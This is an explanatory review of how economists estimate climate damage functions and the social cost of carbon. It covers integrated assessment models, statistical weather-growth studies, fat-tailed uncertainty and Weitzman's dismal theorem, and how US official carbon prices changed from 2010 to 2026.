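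The GIVE model is a leading modern example, with separate damage functions for farming, energy use, sea-level rise, and deaths from heat and cold, most of them broken down by region. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports that replacing the DICE-2016 damage function with these raised the social cost of carbon from $59 to $80 a tonne, with everything else kept the same and a near-term discount rate of 3%. At a 2% rate, two damage functions taken from pooled studies gave results between 18% below and 11% above the paper's preferred figure. This agreement is some evidence that modellers can't get whatever answer they like.

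But a sum of sectors includes only the harms that someone has studied. Any other harm counts as zero, as carbon dioxide did in the fuel economy rule of 2006. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation*, cite a literature search that found 467 ways in which climate hazards had recently affected people, from health to infrastructure. They also say that the damage estimates in cost-benefit IAMs still tend to draw on impact studies from the 1990s. Pindyck's charge is a little unfair to such models, because they do rest on evidence, even if it is old. But a new version of a model may contain much less new research than its date suggests.

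Another way to estimate damages is to ask experts. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 natural and social scientists and found an "enormous" range in their estimates. He asked about 3 °C of warming by 2090, 6 °C by 2175 and 6 °C by 2090. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, 18 of the experts gave figures for economic damage. For 3 °C, two expected a loss of less than 0.3% of world output and two expected more than 15%. Natural scientists were much more pessimistic than mainstream economists, with environmental economists in between.

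Part of this disagreement was about which losses to count. Experts who expected large losses tended to place a larger share of them outside the market, where national accounts do not record them. Averaging the answers hides that difference, and the average would have been higher if the survey had included more ecologists and fewer economists.

Expert surveys can also supply the shape of the damage function. Roughgarden and Schneider fitted a curve through each expert's answers for 3 °C and 6 °C, so the exponent followed from the answers instead of being fixed at 2. Most of the alternative damage estimates they tried in DICE led to considerably higher carbon taxes than the original function. Pindyck would rely on expert opinion and do without the large models. Howard and Sylvan (2016) reply that expert opinion is better used to set the models' uncertain parameters. Under either proposal, the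 shape of the curve at high temperatures would be based on the opinions of more people than the modeller, but it would still be a matter of opinion.

Economists also pool existing studies and fit a curve through their results. Tol did this in 2009 with fourteen estimates, and the curve showed a net benefit from modest warming. He published a correction in 2014 because he had dropped the minus signs from two estimates in his table, and one of those errors had carried over into the curve. With so few estimates, one wrong sign can change the curve noticeably. *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, Tol's later update with more data, confirmed some of his earlier findings and overturned others. Its central estimate is a loss at every level of warming.

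Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and not so far between*, argued that earlier damage curves fitted to pooled estimates were too flat. Many published estimates repeat or build on older ones, so counting each one separately gives the same evidence extra weight. After they dropped duplicates and allowed for differences in method, their preferred function raised the social cost of carbon in DICE-2013 three- to fourfold. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* found prices slightly more than three times as high under Howard and Sterner's function as under Nordhaus's.

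Tol thinks that Howard and Sterner misread some papers and counted some estimates twice, despite their efforts to avoid doing so. He also objects that they analysed studies of weather together with studies of climate. This objection is serious because the two kinds of study measure different things. Pooling studies reduces random error, but it cannot remove a mistake that most of them share, and someone still has to decide which studies to include.

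### What weather can reveal

The approach that has grown fastest since Pindyck's first article uses statistics on past weather and economic growth. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the study that most later work responds to. They used yearly records of temperature and gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, for 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. In effect, they tested whether each country's economy grew more slowly in years that were unusually hot for that country. They removed the effects of shocks that hit the whole world in a given year and of each country's long-run trend.

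The resulting curve was hump-shaped, with growth fastest at an average temperature of 13 °C. The three economists applied it to a scenario with very high emissions, in which the world is 4.3 °C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation. They projected that world income that year would be 23% lower than without warming.

Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, tested how much that figure depended on the choices behind it. When they ran the same equation on a sample about 4% smaller, it gave a loss of 49%. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel had reported that about 30% of their simulations with resampled data produced a gain.

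Much of this instability comes from the distinction between level effects and growth effects. Suppose a permanent rise in temperature cuts output by 0.5% in its first year. If this is a level effect, output stays 0.5% below its old path for as long as the warming lasts. If it is a growth effect, the economy loses another 0.5% every year, and after 80 years it is a third smaller than it would have been. Errors in estimating a growth effect also compound, so a small uncertainty about the yearly effect becomes a large uncertainty about output in 2100. If the true effect were a yearly gain of 0.5%, the economy would end up about 49% larger.

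Growth in the year after a single hot year can help distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. A level effect disappears after the hot year, so growth should be unusually fast as output catches up. With a growth effect there is no rebound, and output stays permanently below the path it would otherwise have followed.

Newell and colleagues estimated 800 versions of the relationship. They combined five treatments of temperature (one of which left it out), five of rainfall, four assumptions about levels, growth and delayed effects, and eight ways of controlling for other trends. They tested each version by fitting it to about 20 years of data and using it to predict the next five. They repeated the test backwards in time and with randomly chosen fifths of the data. In each of the three tests, they kept every version they could not statistically distinguish from the best, which left 60,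 53 and 32 versions.

The version that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel preferred failed every test. Its separate trend for each country fitted past data closely but predicted poorly. Among the growth versions that passed, the 95% range for the effect of warming on world GDP in 2100 ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. For the level versions that passed, it ran from a loss of 8.5% to a gain of 1.8%, centred on a loss of 1–2%.

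A small shift in the curve relating temperature to economic growth can change whether warming helps or hurts. The United States, Japan and China produced over 40% of world output in 2010, and their average temperatures were all about 14 °C. If growth peaks at 13 °C, further warming hurts all three. In one of the surviving growth versions, growth peaks at 15.4 °C, and 2 °C of warming helps them.

The tests could not establish with 95% confidence whether level or growth versions predict better, or even show that including temperature improves the predictions. A flexible curve in temperature accounts for less than 1% of the variation in countries' output, so even if heat does harm output, the effect is hard to detect among those of wars, recessions and policy. In versions that allow for delayed effects, however, Newell and colleagues found the rebound that a level effect implies. They also found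 a reasonably clear loss of output in hot, poor countries.

This evidence supports the IAMs Pindyck criticised more than it supports his own suggestion that warming should be expected to reduce the growth rate of GDP, not just its level. He made that suggestion in 2013, citing early statistical studies. Newell and colleagues re-examined one of those studies, by Dell, Jones and Olken, and interpreted its delayed effects as a sign of a temporary loss of output.

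The level results fall short of confirming DICE. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 6.4% at 4.3 °C, several times the centre of Newell and colleagues' range, partly because it includes tipping points and losses that do not appear in GDP. Neither of these can be checked against statistics on national output.

The choice between these sources can reverse a policy conclusion. Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, put the damage estimates of Burke, Hsiang and Miguel into DICE. The median optimal warming was just above 2 °C, compared with 2.6 °C in Barrage and Nordhaus's standard run. Most of the alternative versions they tried gave a similar result, but those versions also assume that temperature affects growth, which is the point in dispute.

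### Estimates since 2024

The largest recent challenge to the usual figures comes from measuring a different temperature. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, point out that the usual studies remove anything that affects all countries in the same year. If a globally warm year brings more droughts and storms everywhere, these studies miss the harm common to all countries. Bilal and Känzig therefore relate world output to average global temperature, including over the oceans.

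Bilal and Känzig isolate unexpected changes in global temperature, such as those from volcanic eruptions and El Niño, and follow GDP for ten years after each one. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise, scaled up to 1 °C, lowers world GDP per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% range of 6% to 22%. In data for 43 countries going back to 1860, the loss reaches 18%. These temperature changes partly fade, so Bilal and Känzig calculate that a permanent rise of 1 °C would do more harm. The January 2026 revision of their paper puts the long-run loss at over 20%. In DICE-2023, by contrast, going from 1 °C to 2 °C of warming lowers output by about 1%.

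When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, they get a loss of only about 3% per degree, in line with earlier work, so the new result comes from the change of measure. Their explanation is also physically sensible, since extreme rain, wind and drought depend on ocean temperatures and moisture around the world. Increases in four types of extreme event account for about half the effect.

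Using global temperature leaves far fewer temperature observations. All 173 countries share a single figure each year, so the shorter dataset has only 60. A few warm years that happened to coincide with recessions could have a large influence on the estimates. Bilal and Känzig address this by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, by leaving out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and by splitting the period, and the estimates remain similar. These are good checks, but the record is still short. The main estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. Bilal and Känzig's November 2024 version put the loss from 1 °C of warming at 12%. The social cost of carbon changed much less, from $1,367 a tonne to a figure "in excess of $1,200".

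The EDHEC Climate Institute (2026), a research centre at a French business school, recommends treating the result with methodological care and not dismissing it as an outlier. That seems right. The institute also notes that the paper has already entered Howard and Sterner's collection of estimates. A pooled curve that includes both 3% and 20% per degree will fall between them, but there may be no good reason to think that the true figure does.

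Other researchers have kept local temperature but measured it in more detail. Projections of damage usually add the expected rise in a region's yearly average temperature to every day of the year, although summers in much of the northern mid-latitudes and winters at high latitudes are warming faster than that average. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner examine this shortcut in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, dated 22 November 2026, using daily temperatures and economic growth in 1,659 regions within countries. They find that it leaves out 0.052 percentage points of lost growth a year by mid-century, with a range of 0.015 to 0.088. Including this loss raises the estimated damage by about 16%.

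The error disappears if the projection gets each month's average warming right, so it comes from seasonal differences in warming, not day-to-day variation. Fillon and colleagues had estimated the extra damage at 25% in their November 2025 draft. Either figure is evidence against DICE's assumption that a single yearly temperature is enough to determine damage. But a 16% correction is small compared with the gap between level and growth effects. Because the correction applies to growth, its size in 2100 also depends on whether warming affects the level of output or its growth rate, which is unresolved.

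A related problem is that national averages smooth out local extremes. In its own study of regional economies, the EDHEC Climate Institute reports that damage is substantially larger when estimated region by region. Errors are also easier to miss in finer data, as the retraction of a prominent regional study by Kotz and colleagues showed.

### How much of the charge survives

Economists have now measured the effects of heat on crops, deaths, work and output in many places, so Pindyck's statement that there is no data to draw on is wrong. It was already an exaggeration when he made it, as his own references to research on farming and mortality suggest. The figure of 3.12% at 3 °C has identifiable sources, and anyone who rejects one of its parts can subtract it.

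His complaint about theory still holds. Newell and colleagues also start from the premise that theory does not prescribe a form for the relationship, and their 800 attempts did not identify one from the data. The newest tools also contain assumptions about shape. Climate Impact Lab's *FlexDamage* (2026) provides damage functions fitted to detailed regional projections. These relax one assumption in DICE by letting damage grow faster or more slowly than income, but they still use a quadratic in temperature.

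The size of the loss is also unsettled within the temperature range that DICE covers. For warming from 1 °C to 2 °C, Bilal and Känzig's estimate is about twenty times DICE's. That disagreement is more troubling for policy than the choice between a squared and a cubed damage function, because it concerns temperatures that people alive today will experience. But it is a disagreement about evidence, so more data and better methods could narrow it.

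Damages at 5 or 6 °C of warming are much harder to estimate. Comparing France with present-day Egypt doesn't isolate the effect of heat, because the two countries also differ in history, institutions and wealth. Nor does Egypt today trade with a world that is 5 °C hotter or face the sea level of such a world. Studies of weather avoid the differences between countries by comparing each country with itself, but they observe only brief and mostly small departures from normal. They may overstate the harm if people adapt better to slow, predictable warming than to one freak summer. They may also understate it, because no economic record includes the collapse of an ice sheet. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their figure for permanent warming has the same limitation, since it assumes that the relationship they estimated continues to hold beyond the temperature movements in their data.

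Economists can learn little about the exponent from recent experience. At 1.5 °C of warming, the quadratic curve in the table gives a loss of 0.78% of output and the cubic 0.39%. That difference of about 0.4% of output is too small to detect when a typical country's growth in Newell and colleagues' data varies by about 6 percentage points from year to year. But at 6 °C, the two curves differ by one-eighth of the world's output.

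## Can probability distributions make up for not knowing the right equation?

Modellers who are unsure of a coefficient can replace it with a probability distribution. They draw a value at random, run the model, record the answer and repeat this, often thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of answers instead of one.

The working group behind the first official American carbon prices used probability distributions on a large scale. According to Metcalf and Stock, the group ran three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, under five scenarios each. For each combination of model and scenario, it drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. That made 150,000 runs for each discount rate. In the group's 2016 update, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $42 at a 3% discount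 rate, and one run in twenty gave a figure above $123. A few runs with very high damage raised the average above the median.

A regulator learns more from a spread like this than from a single number, but the spread includes only the uncertainties that the modellers have expressed as distributions.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* separates uncertainty about a parameter, which has a fixed but unknown true value, from structural uncertainty, which comes from the simplifications in the model itself. The damage function has both kinds. Suppose a modeller keeps DICE's squared curve and gives equal probability to half the standard coefficient, the standard coefficient and double it. At 6 °C of warming, a simulation that draws from these values gives losses of 6% to 25% of output, averaging 15%. With a cubic curve fitted to the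 same damage estimate at 3 °C, the same draws give losses of 12% to 50%, averaging 29%. More draws would make each average more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

A modeller can also draw the equation at random. The American group in effect did this when it gave its three models equal weight. Metcalf and Stock point out that equal weights imply the models are equally credible, although they differ strikingly and FUND gave lower damage at every temperature. Equal weighting is still a judgement about probability, and it gives no weight to equations nobody has written down.

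The review cites a 2018 comparison of six IAMs in which Gillingham and colleagues found that uncertain parameters mattered more for the social cost of carbon than differences between models. This gives some support to the use of Monte Carlo methods, although the models can share a mistake, as pooled damage studies can.

Even with the right equation and the right distributions, ordinary Monte Carlo simulation ignores aversion to uncertainty, because each run finds the best policy for a world in which everyone already knows the climate sensitivity. Suppose the best carbon price is $20 if sensitivity is low and $200 if it is high, with even odds. The average across runs is $110. A government that must choose one price before it knows the sensitivity may want a higher one, because underpricing when sensitivity is high could cost far more than overpricing when it is low.

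Some methods need no probabilities. A "max-min" rule picks the policy with the best worst case. A "min-max regret" rule measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy under each model, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Someone still has to choose the candidate models, and under max-min a single extreme model can determine which policy is chosen.

### Three distributions with the same mean and variance

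Pindyck doubts the equations and also argues that modellers don't know which probability distributions to put into them. He had already tested how much the choice of distribution matters in *The Climate Policy Dilemma* (2012).

Pindyck used three distributions for warming in 2100, each with a mean of 3 °C, a standard deviation of 2.1 °C and the same minimum. The first, a gamma distribution, has a thin upper tail, so the probability of extreme warming drops off quickly. The other two have fat tails, which shrink more slowly than exponentially. One is a Fréchet distribution, and the other comes from a simple climate model by Roe and Baker in which the strength of feedbacks is uncertain. For each, he calculated society's willingness to pay, meaning the largest share of consumption it should give up, now and for ever, to keep warming in 2100 to 3 °C or less.

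The thin-tailed gamma distribution gave the highest willingness to pay, while the Roe-Baker distribution gave a very low one even though it has the fattest tail. If two distributions have the same variance, the one with more weight at the far extreme must have less somewhere else. From the parameters Pindyck reports, the chance of warming between 5 and 8 °C is about 13% under the gamma and 7% under Roe-Baker. Warming in that range is probable enough to affect willingness to pay more than the remote extremes do.

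This result also depends on his damage equation, which is mild. In that equation, warming of 4 °C lowers output in 2100 by 3% and warming of 10 °C lowers it by only about 7%, so the far tail adds little. When Pindyck doubled the effect of warming, willingness to pay roughly doubled. Under the gamma distribution it came close to 10% of output, but only with no discounting of future wellbeing and a φ near 1. His test shows that a mean and a variance are not enough to determine the answer, but it leaves open whether fat tails are important, since a steeper damage curve could make them decisive.

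The choice of distribution alone can determine whether a policy trigger is met. For example, a law might require emergency measures once the chance of more than 10 °C of warming passes 1%. With Pindyck's parameters, that chance is about 0.7% under the gamma distribution and 1.3% under the Fréchet, so the law would apply only under the Fréchet. Pindyck considers both distributions credible, and there is too little evidence about such temperatures to choose between them.

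### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a more troubling result about fat tails, which he called the "dismal theorem". His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after all climate damage. He asks what one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth today:

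value = b × E[C^(−φ)]

Here b is a discount for time, E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, and C^(−φ) is the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who consume C. If φ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Weitzman compares this width to climate sensitivity because it scales everything else up or down. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations, such as published studies, so there is always some chance that it is much larger than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one (Student's t-distribution), whose tail shrinks only as a power of the size of the disaster.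 More observations raise the power, but no finite number makes the tail thin.

The average value of an extra unit of consumption depends on how fast the probability of a disaster shrinks compared with how fast the value of an extra unit grows. Let x be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. If φ is 2, doubling x from 10 to 20 raises the value of an extra unit by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The probability falls by a factor of only about 1,000 under a fat tail that shrinks with the tenth power of x, but by a factor of more than 10^65 under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Worse and worse disasters therefore contribute less and less to the average under the bell curve, but eventually contribute more and more under the fat tail, which makes the average infinite.

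When x is 10, consumption is less than 0.005% of today's, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. He models this on the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the money people accept in return for small risks of death. If φ is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption when the value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. The minimum makes the average finite, but an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. As the assumed value of survival rises, the average rises without limit, however much evidence people have.

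This undermines the idea of an optimal carbon price. Without a minimum, a policy that guaranteed even a little more future consumption would justify any sacrifice today, so the calculation gives no usable price. Setting a minimum makes the price finite, but the price may then depend mainly on which minimum the modeller chose. Weitzman adds that a credible simulation would have to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, which no IAM of the time did. Such outcomes are also hard to sample, because 10,000 random draws have a 99% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event.

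Weitzman's own estimates of the tail were rough. From 22 studies he took a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. After allowing for greenhouse gases released by warming soils and seabeds, he assumed a 5% chance of 10 °C and a 1% chance of 20 °C for the eventual warming. The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, but that doesn't by itself make the tail thin. He also argued that a physical upper limit on temperature would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how much damage very high temperatures below that limit would do.

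Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Pindyck notes that the theorem's infinite result disappears if that value has a maximum.

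Whether the theorem applies also depends on the damage function, whose correct form nobody knows. In DICE-2007's form, extreme warming reduces consumption roughly in proportion to 1/T², where T is the temperature increase. With a φ of 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption then rises with the fourth power of T, much more slowly than in Weitzman's exponential case. The average of that value is finite if the probability of warming exceeding T falls faster than 1/T⁴.

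Nordhaus's reply deals well with the infinity, but does less to address the sensitivity that remains after Weitzman imposes a minimum. Metcalf and Stock take a sensible middle position. They argue that the details of the theorem depend on functional form, but that risk aversion can still justify paying a large sum for insurance against catastrophe.

### Putting the risk inside the model

*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) prices that insurance directly. Its model is a tree of decisions from 2020 to 2250. At each branching point, a planner chooses how much to cut emissions without knowing which branch comes next, and fewer futures remain possible as time passes. The welfare function has separate parameters for dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time, whereas in DICE φ governs both.

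Bauer and colleagues also treat the damage function as uncertain. For each simulated future, they pick one of three damage curves at random, draw coefficients for it, and add an allowance for tipping points. The worst combinations cost half of world output or more, so the planner cuts emissions heavily at the start to rule them out. The carbon price begins high and falls as technology improves, whereas in DICE it rises over time. At a discount rate of 2%, warming in 2100 is about 1.5 °C, compared with 2.1 °C in DICE-2023 at the same rate. The models also differ in their damage curves and in the cost of cutting emissions, so risk does not explain the whole gap. If cutting emissions costs more, the 1.5 °C rises to 1.7 °C.

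This approach makes the planner act before learning the truth, which corrects a real fault in ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. But all three damage curves have the same form, a term in T plus a term in T², so the model doesn't include a cubic. The damage coefficients come from thin-tailed bell curves and the tree has a finite number of branches, so the model rules out the dismal theorem by construction. The results also still depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, warming passes 2 °C by 2100. When Bauer and colleagues varied their assumptions, the discount rate explained most of the variation in near-term prices and the risk-aversion parameter explained little.

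Adding risk can have a much larger effect in other models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* reports that five interacting tipping points raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold in a version of DICE with random events.

### The model in the expert's head

Defenders of IAMs say that abandoning the models would not remove the guesswork. As Pindyck summarizes their case, experts who offer an opinion also rely on a mental model, so it is better to make the model explicit. Metcalf and Stock report a related argument from the modeller John Weyant, who attributes the uncertainty in IAMs more to gaps in science and economics than to flaws in the models. Those gaps would remain if governments stopped using the models.

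The defence is strong on inspection, because readers can take out any part of DICE's damage estimate that they distrust, which they can't do with an expert's hunch. It is weaker on authority. Pindyck thinks that a complicated computer model gives a guess a "veneer of scientific legitimacy", as he believes happened with *The Limits to Growth* in the 1970s. That danger exists even with the best available model, and publishing the equations reduces it only if the people who use the results also look at the equations.

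Metcalf and Stock also object to replacing the models with a panel of experts. They doubt that others could replicate the panel's reasoning, and they expect politics to affect its membership, because governments usually balance panels by viewpoint. They add that a panel barred from using IAMs would exclude many of the people who know most, and that a court might find its conclusions arbitrary. Their worry about politics is sound, but their objection to barring IAMs does not apply to Pindyck's 2015 proposal, which lets experts base their opinions on IAMs.

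### Asking about catastrophe

Pindyck would ask economists and climate scientists for the chance of a catastrophic fall in output, whatever the route by which warming causes it. In his example, the experts consider a world 50 years from now with no climate policy. They give a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is 7.5%. The experts also estimate the total cut in emissions that would prevent these outcomes, and the price follows from a simple division:

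social cost of carbon ≈ present value of the avoided losses / tonnes of emissions avoided

As a rough example, suppose world output is $135 trillion today and grows by 2% a year, and the 7.5% loss starts in year 50 and is permanent. If preventing the loss requires cutting emissions by 1,500 billion tonnes, the price is about $130 a tonne at a discount rate of 4% and about $410 at 3%. An advantage of this calculation is that anyone can follow it and dispute each input. But the result is still just as sensitive to the discount rate, and the probabilities have no firmer basis than those in a Monte Carlo simulation. The result is also the average damage per tonne avoided, not the damage from one more tonne.

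Pindyck later ran such a survey and published it as *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). The experts' answers varied widely and implied a price of $200 a tonne or more. When he trimmed the outliers and focused on experts who were highly confident in their answers, the price fell to between $80 and $100, still well above the American government's figures from IAMs. But his choice of which answers to keep had cut the price by at least half, so the survey did not remove the analyst's discretion.

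Focusing on catastrophe also raises the question of how much to spend on preventing other catastrophes. In *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, Pindyck imagines a society that would pay 10% of output to prevent a climate catastrophe if that were the only threat. If it also faced five or six others, such as nuclear terrorism or an uncontrollable virus, and would pay 10% to prevent each one on its own, it would probably refuse to spend 60 or 70% of output on preventing them all. It would therefore pay less to prevent each one.

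Pindyck does not think the models' failure justifies weak policy. In 2012 he left open whether deep emissions cuts were justified, but said that any case for them had to rest on the possibility of catastrophe. By 2015 he wrote that this possibility should be the main reason for a stringent policy. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* quotes a later version of the 2015 essay, in which he prefers a simple test of a few key parameters to a Monte Carlo simulation with ad hoc distributions. He also rejects giving up on the social cost of carbon.

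Research on monetary policy supports the view that doubt about a model doesn't justify inaction. Metcalf and Stock cite a 1967 argument by William Brainard that policymakers who are unsure of their model should act more cautiously. They also cite a 2002 model by Marc Giannoni in which a stronger response is the best protection against a bad outcome. Which advice applies to carbon depends on whether cutting emissions too little would be worse than cutting them too much.

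## What happened when governments and central banks relied on the numbers?

The American government had an official social cost of carbon from 2010 until 2025. Over those years, the figure agencies used for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 ranged from $1 to $190, mostly because officials changed how they discounted future losses and whose losses they counted. In 2025 the White House told agencies to stop pricing emissions almost entirely. In 2024 a group of central banks adopted a damage function from a newly published study, which its authors retracted a year later.

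### One value from three models

The 2010 working group used DICE, FUND and PAGE without trying to decide which was right. It kept each model's own damage function and standardised most of the rest, including the constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The 3% came from federal guidance, which based it on what people earn on safe savings. The group added 2.5% because future interest rates are uncertain, and 5% in case damage is greatest in futures where people are rich.

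The equally weighted averages at those rates were $35, $21 and $5 for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. The group also published the 95th percentile at 3%, which was $65, to show how bad the damage might be. Agencies mostly treated the $21 as the main estimate.

The three models behind that average disagreed widely. At a 3% discount rate, the mean was about $30 in PAGE, $28 in DICE and $6 in FUND. At 5%, FUND's mean was slightly below zero, which implies that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide had a small net benefit in that model. Without FUND, the main estimate would have been $29.

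The group counted damage worldwide, since a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. It guessed that 7% to 23% of the damage would fall on the United States and warned that this range was highly speculative.

In 2013 the group ran newer versions of the same three models. At the 3% discount rate, the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from $26 to $43, and small corrections brought it to $42 by 2016. The discount rates, scenarios and climate sensitivity had not changed, so the whole increase of about 60% came from the modellers' revisions. This was the closest the official value ever came to a purely scientific update, although one of the new versions, the 2009 PAGE, had a partly circular calibration.

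In 2016 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the Energy Department's use of the social cost of carbon, including its count of worldwide damage, in setting efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators.

The National Academies reviewed the method in January 2017 and recommended using one framework instead of averaging three complete models. The framework would have separate modules for population and growth, climate, damage, and discounting, so that specialists could replace a weak module without changing the others. The Academies also recommended making the discount rate depend on economic growth, as in the Ramsey rule, and updating the estimates about every five years. They concluded that damage to the United States alone could be estimated in principle, but that the existing models left out too many of the ways harm abroad affects the country.

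### Down to $1, then up to $190

President Trump disbanded the working group two months later. He ordered agencies to return to Circular A-4, the 2003 federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which focuses on effects within the United States and recommends discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the same three models on the same scenarios but counted only the damage to the United States. At a 3% discount rate, the estimated US damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 was about $7, compared with $50 worldwide (both in 2018 dollars). At 7%, the US estimate was about $1.

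Counting only domestic harm divided the value by seven, and the higher discount rate divided it by seven again. None of the reduction came from new science. Part of the domestic figure rested on EPA's assumption that the United States would suffer 10% of the total harm, because the version of DICE it used treats the world as a single region.

There are arguments for both changes. Governments usually judge a regulation by its effects on their own citizens, and 7% is a rough measure of what private investment earns before tax. But if every country prices a tonne at only its own share of the harm, the world will cut emissions far less than each country's own estimate of the global harm would justify. And at 7%, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $1.15 today, so even very large damage that far off adds little to the price. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected a domestic-only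 price for methane that the Interior Department had used to justify repealing a rule on gas wasted at wells on public land.

President Biden re-established the group in January 2021, and it reissued the 2016 values adjusted for inflation, which raised the $42 figure to $51. EPA meanwhile built a new estimate along the lines the National Academies had proposed. Its December 2023 report drew its damage estimates from three sources: the Climate Impact Lab's regional projections, the sector estimates in GIVE, and Howard and Sterner's pooled curve. EPA gave the three equal weight, as the group had done with its models in 2010. EPA estimated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, using near-term discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively, and treated $190 as the central value.

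Both the old and new estimates include one at a 2.5% discount rate, so we can separate the effect of the rate from that of the new modules in the rise from $51 to $190. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% in the old models raises the estimate from $51 to $76. Switching to the new modules at 2.5% raises it to $120, and lowering the rate to 2% raises it to $190. The discount rate accounts for a factor of about 2.4 and the new modules for a factor of about 1.6. Part of the modules' effect comes from EPA's new way of handling growth and risk in the discounting, so the part due to evidence about climate and damage is probably smaller.

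EPA had evidence for the lower discount rate too, because returns on safe assets had fallen since 2003. But that evidence was about bond markets, and the lower rate more than doubled the official estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Change in the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars) | Models and evidence | Discount rate | Domestic harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016: $32 to $51 | × 1.6 | none | none |
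| 2016 to 2017: $51 to $7, or $1 at the higher rate | none | ÷ 7 (for the $1) | ÷ 7 |
| 2021: back to $51 | none | reversed | reversed |
| 2021 to 2023: $51 to $190 | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | none |

Over thirteen years, improvements to the models multiplied the value by about two and a half. Officials' decisions about how to discount future damages and whether to count damages abroad changed it by a factor of about fifty and then changed it back.

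### From an uncertain value to no value

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group again and withdrew its documents. On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only to the minimum extent. He expected the cases in which an agency would have to put a money value on emissions to be "few to none".

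Agencies that still had to count tonnes of emissions were told not to put a dollar value on them, because "the uncertainties in performing monetized impacts quantifications are too great". Clark argued that comparing highly uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs and benefits would mislead the public. If an appeals court ruled that a statute required a dollar value, agencies were to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow the court's reading of the law in other cases.

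Clark's worry about false precision resembles Pindyck's complaint that a computer model makes a guess look more authoritative than it is, and the history of the $190 figure offers some support for it. Modellers also concede several of the uncertainties Clark lists, such as future growth, technology and the discount rate.

His conclusion doesn't follow. Leaving the price out of a cost-benefit total counts it as $0, as happened in the 2006 fuel economy rule. This replaces a wide range of estimates with a single value near the bottom of that range, which no one has to defend. The first item on Clark's list is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. But even someone who thought there was a 50% chance that emissions do no harm should halve DICE's price from $66 to $33, not drop it.

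EPA's largest deregulation under this policy, the February 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, shows how much the missing price can matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expected the repeal to add emissions equivalent to 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2055. Two years earlier, EPA had priced the climate benefits of the standards and found net benefits of about $2 trillion for the rule on cars and vans and $280 billion for the one on heavy trucks. In 2026 it put no price on the extra emissions, or on the deaths and illness from the soot and smog that come with them. Its four scenarios for the repeal ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion.

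In the most favourable scenario, the repeal breaks even if a tonne of emissions costs about $111 ($920 billion divided by 8,300 million tonnes). It would have a net benefit of about $500 billion at $51 a tonne and a net loss of about $660 billion at $190. These figures are rough because they ignore inflation and the timing of the emissions, but they show that the choice of price can turn a net benefit into a net loss.

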